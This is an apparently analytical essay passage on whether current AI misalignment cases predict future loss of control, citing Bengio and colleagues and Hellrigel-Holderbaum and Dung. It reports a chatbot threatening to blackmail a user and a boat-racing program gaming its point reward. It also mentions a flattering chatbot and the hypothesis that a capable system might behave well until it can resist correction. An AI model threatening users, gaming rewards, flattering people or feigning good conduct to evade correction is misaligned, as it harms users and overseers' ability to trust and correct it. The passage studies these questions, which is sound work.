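These choices also affect what people expect from more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user. They call the chatbot misaligned in the sense that nobody intended such output, but say it is unclear whether cases like this foreshadow anything worse. They also think there is too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of control.

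The opposite view starts from the claim, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept, that one can speak of goals even in current AI systems. If so, current cases of misalignment may share features that will persist. The boat-racing program and ChatGPT were trained very differently, yet both behaved in ways their developers had not fully foreseen. Finishing the race would have been easier than finding the best loop for collecting points, so lack of skill does not explain the boat-racing program's behavior. Training therefore seems to normally produce some mismatch between what developers want and what a system learns to pursue, and developers have to work to remove it.

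On this view, greater capability makes the mismatch harder to deal with, partly because a stronger system's work may be too advanced for its developers to check. A system that understands its own situation might also behave well until it can resist correction. But a more capable model may also learn more accurately from people's feedback, and companies have less reason to deploy a system that doesn't do what they want.

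The precedents support part of this argument. They came from different kinds of software, and ordinary testing missed the fault in each of the two best-documented cases. They also weaken the reassurance that companies won't deploy misaligned systems, because hospitals found the cost program useful and many people liked the flattering chatbot. A company won't know to hold back a misaligned system that does well on the company's own measures.

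These cases offer much less support for the fear that such systems will resist correction. The cost program's manufacturer worked with its critics to change the target, and OpenAI restored its earlier model in about a day. Neither system could have interfered with these corrections. Researchers have to look to agents for evidence about systems that can interfere, and agents' abilities are changing quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, but Mythos 5 adapted to such obstacles five months later.
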